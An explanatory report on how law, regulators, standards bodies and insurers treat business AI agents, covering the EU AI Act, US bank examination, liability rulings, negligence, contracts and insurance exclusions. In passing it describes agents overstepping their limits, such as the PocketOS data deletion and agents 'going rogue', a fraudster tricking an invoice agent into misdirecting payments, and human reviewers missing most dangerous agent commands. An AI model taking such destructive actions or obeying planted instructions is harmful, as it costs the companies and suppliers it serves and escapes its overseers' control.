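The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and its heaviest duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. It has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act's general definition of an AI system covers them.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* gives the list of high-risk uses. These matter most for business agents:

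- selecting job applicants, including filtering their applications;
- deciding on promotion or dismissal, assigning tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring workers' performance;
- judging whether a person is creditworthy, except to detect fraud;
- assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance.

An agent that pays suppliers or writes code is therefore not normally high-risk, even if it could ruin the company that uses it. Lawmakers wrote the list to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not companies' money.

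An agent's intended purpose determines whether it is classed as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a company cannot avoid this class just by adding a human reviewer or splitting the work among several agents. For example, an agent that extracts facts from CVs and another that ranks the applicants count as a single hiring system. The high-risk list includes checks on a sole trader's personal finances but not credit checks on companies.

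The draft also describes a legal risk for companies that use general-purpose agents. If a company buys an office agent that its supplier never intended for hiring and uses it to rank job applicants, the company has changed the agent's purpose. It may then take on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for a system's maker. These duties go well beyond those of a user. The European Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

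### What users of high-risk systems will have to do

The Act calls a company that uses an AI system a deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. The right-hand column below lists suggested evidence for each duty.

| Duty | Evidence a company could keep |
|---|---|
| Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The reviewer's name, training record and written power to stop the agent |
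| Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions | Alerts, sampled decisions and the action taken on each |
| Suspend the system, and tell the provider and the authorities, if it may present a risk even when used as instructed | Results of a stop drill and copies of dated notices |
| Report a serious incident immediately, to the provider first | A contact list and a record of each report |
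| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | A successful test of retrieving an old entry |
| Inform workers, and people affected by the system's decisions | Copies of the notices |

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says an organisational chart is not enough to prove oversight. It recommends recording who reviews the system, what they may decide, what makes them intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

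Even good evidence of oversight doesn't prove that the oversight works. Article 26 requires a competent reviewer but sets no minimum for how many harmful actions the reviewer must catch, and the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. The duty to keep logs covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a company whose provider holds the logs could comply and still be unable to reconstruct a decision.

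### Which dates apply in December 2026

None of the duties in Article 26 apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

If a private company's high-risk system is already in use when the rules start, it will be exempt until its design changes significantly. A company that starts using a hiring agent in 2026 might therefore avoid the duties for some time. Agents often receive new models, so companies and regulators may disagree over whether a new model counts as a significant change.

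Parts of the EU AI Act already apply. They ban AI systems that manipulate people harmfully or exploit their vulnerabilities, and they require companies to support their staff in learning about AI. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also covered agents that interact with people, such as one that emails suppliers.

Other laws may matter more for an ordinary business agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several that can apply alongside the AI Act, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), cybersecurity rules and the revised Product Liability Directive. If the invoice agent emails sole traders' bank details to a stranger, the GDPR usually gives the company 72 hours from discovering the breach to tell the data protection authority. To do that, the company needs records of whose details the agent sent.

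The Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer liable for certain harm from a defective product even if nobody proves the manufacturer was careless. But it compensates individuals, for example for injuries or damage to their property, so a company that loses its database cannot use it to claim against an agent's maker.

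### What US bank examiners look for

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. In April, the OCC (2026) and two other regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk. The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* quotes a footnote saying that a bank's own risk management should still guide its controls for anything the guidance omits.

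A later OCC (2026) framework tells examiners how to assess agents. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", following an October executive order, so bank staff who search for "AI" may not find it. Its main principle is that controls should be stronger where a failure would be more serious, however simple the technology. An agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

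The framework has six pillars. An examiner applying them to an agent that makes payments might ask for the following.

| Pillar | Evidence for a payments agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | A written list of the payments it may make |
| Risk | An estimate of the largest loss before someone intervenes |
| Control | Tests in which the payment system refuses forbidden payments |
| Oversight | The name of the person accountable for the agent |
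| Resilience | Results of a drill in which staff stop the agent and pay suppliers without it |
| Assurance | Recent tests and audits showing that the controls still work |

Much of this evidence would also belong in the bank's assurance case. But the framework sets no acceptable failure rate and leaves examiners to judge what suits each bank. It doesn't require a bank to set a separate limit on how much AI risk it will accept, because an agent's mistakes fall under familiar categories such as operational or credit risk.

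State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Six people familiar with the matter said that banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

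### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

The best-known ruling concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked it about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay him the difference and argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information.

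In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada could not explain why a customer should trust one page of the site more than another. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

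The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave advice, which Moffatt then acted on. Courts have ruled much less often on software that acts on its own, but a few cases suggest how they may reason.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that many employers use to screen job applicants. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, the supplier, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent by rejecting applicants for them. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. The ruling shows that a supplier may share responsibility when an employer hands over a decision, but it does not relieve the employer of responsibility.

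In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, another federal judge in California issued a preliminary order in March 2026 against a browser agent that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with the customers' permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court then put the order on hold. The dispute shows that a company whose agent logs into suppliers' websites may need the suppliers' permission too.

An agent can also bind a company to a contract. Under a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two computer systems can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A company may therefore have to pay for a subscription its agent renewed. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court upheld trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the program.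 That approach suits software with fixed rules but is harder to apply to an agent that chooses steps nobody planned.

A company is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent's autonomy. Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the harm.

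### Why negligence law does not demand perfect control

Someone who sues a company for negligence generally has to prove that it owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. The court asks what a reasonable company would have done with the knowledge available beforehand, so a wrong payment by an AI agent doesn't by itself prove negligence.

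In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. By this test, a company that skipped the previous section's $10 phone call, which would save $40 on average, would be hard to defend. One that rejected the $40,000 review, which would save $1,000 a year, would not be careless. Courts seldom have such exact figures, and not all of them use the formula, but it explains why they can accept an imperfect control.

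The legal test also depends on what the company knew or should have known. Published evaluations show that guardrails and human reviewers miss many harmful actions, so a company would struggle to argue that such a miss was unforeseeable. Its assurance case may help or hurt it in court, because a list of unresolved doubts shows that the company considered the risks, but also that it knew about any it ignored.

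Following common practice may not protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still found the tugs' owner liable because radios were cheap and useful. A company that lets agents delete backups could face the same criticism, even if all its competitors do the same.

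### What contracts add

Reasonable care may not be a defence to a contract claim. If a fraudster tricks the invoice agent into sending the stationery supplier's $400 to the wrong account, the company will usually still owe the supplier that money, however good its controls. Some US courts shift the loss to whichever side was better placed to prevent the fraud, such as a supplier that let a thief take over its email.

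A company may also promise its customers more than the law requires. If it promises that a person will approve every message its agent sends, it needs an approval record for each one, because an average catch rate cannot show that every message was approved. A promise that software enforces, such as a payment limit, is safer.

Software suppliers commonly cap their contractual liability at about a year's fees, so the customer often bears most of the loss. With that cap, a company that pays $6,000 a year for an agent and loses $20,000 through a defect could recover at most $6,000. A buyer can try to negotiate a higher cap, but terms that help it prove what happened, such as access to logs and notice of model changes, may be easier to get.

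### What standards ask for, and who checks

Four initiatives are especially relevant to agents. None is binding unless a law or contract makes it so.

| Initiative | What it asks for | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Standards Initiative, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Industry standards, shared protocols and research on agents' security and identity | Nobody, because it is a programme of work and not a set of requirements |
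| Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Limits on risk before deployment, accountable people, technical controls and informed users | The company itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system with AI policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and internal audits | An outside certification body, if the company wants a certificate |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and tests for agents, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society | An outside auditor, with technical tests repeated at least every quarter |

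NIST launched its initiative in February 2026. It may eventually give courts and customers a common standard, but it offers no certification, so any supplier's claim to be certified under it is false.

Singapore published its framework a month earlier. It is the most direct guide for a company designing a deployment, since it covers limits on an agent's tools, approval of irreversible actions and reviewers' tendency to trust automation too much. It also stresses that organisations remain accountable for what their agents do, but no outsider checks a company's claim to follow the framework.

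An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's process for managing AI, not any individual agent, so a certified company could still leave an access token with unrestricted permissions where an agent can find it.

AIUC-1 examines the agent more directly, because testers try to make the product fail. A certificate still cannot rule out failures too rare for the tests to detect. The supplier usually holds the certificate, and the supplier's auditor has not seen the permissions a particular customer gave the agent. The company behind the standard, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for agents. It therefore has a reason to want tests that predict losses, but it also has a commercial interest in wider adoption of the standard.

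Specialists do not consider this work finished. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts for *AI Security Priorities*. Permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance among the tasks still to be done, auditing protocols seventh, and a risk management framework for agents tenth. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell such services, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

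### What insurers exclude and what they cover

A business usually holds several insurance policies, and an AI agent's mistake may fit none of them. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries to other people and physical damage to their property. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in a company's services, cyber insurance covers attacks and sometimes system failures, and crime insurance covers theft and fraud.

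*When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the PocketOS deletion to ask whether cyber insurance covers losses caused by an AI agent. The agent used a valid token and no intruder was involved, so a policy that pays only after unauthorised access might not cover such a loss, while one that includes accidental system failures might. Cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes new questions about when a policy should pay for what agents do.

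Some insurers are excluding AI-related claims from ordinary policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, to exclude injury and damage arising out of generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked their cover.

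These exclusions are optional, so two similar companies may have very different cover. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), believes many companies have lost AI cover without knowing it. Her company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, so she gains if they take the problem seriously.

In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over how to interpret this wording. Suppose the agent mistakes a forged invoice for a real one and proposes paying it, a clerk approves the payment, and the bank sends the money. The insurer could argue that the loss arose out of AI, and the company could argue that it arose out of fraud and the clerk's mistake. An audit trail that separates what the agent proposed from what the clerk approved would help settle the dispute, though not necessarily in the company's favour.

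Insurers are cautious partly because of litigation. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That count includes far more than agents' mistakes and starts when few people used generative AI, so it is a poor guide to how often agents cause insured losses.

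Specialist cover does exist. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy through Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, which can pay when a model performs worse than it did in the initial assessment. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the risk that remains. Harbor had just raised $10 million, which shows that investors are interested but is weak evidence that the product works.

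Insurers may also rely on what a company said about its controls when it applied for coverage. In 2022, the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy after a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it protected its systems with a second login check, but Travelers said the check covered only the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A company that tells its insurer "a person approves every payment" could face a similar dispute if its agent pays small invoices automatically.

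Insurance is most useful for losses that a company cannot cap with enforced limits. A policy with a $25,000 deductible will pay nothing towards a $10,000 payment error, but it could help a great deal after a leak of 1,200 suppliers' bank details, if no exclusion applies.

### How far practice falls short

The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which academic researchers published in February 2026, examined what developers disclose about 30 prominent agents. It found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may have run tests and kept the results private, but a company that buys one of these agents would often have little evidence to show an examiner or a court unless it did its own testing or obtained results under its contract.

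Evidence about the companies that use agents is weaker. In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 2025, only about one in five said their company had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Respondents judged maturity for themselves, so the other companies may still have had some controls. Deloitte also sells advice on governance. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about specific behaviour, and most admitted to often approving some actions without close review. A company whose reviewers work this way could show a regulator that it had assigned people to oversee the agent, but it would struggle to convince a court that their oversight amounted to reasonable care.
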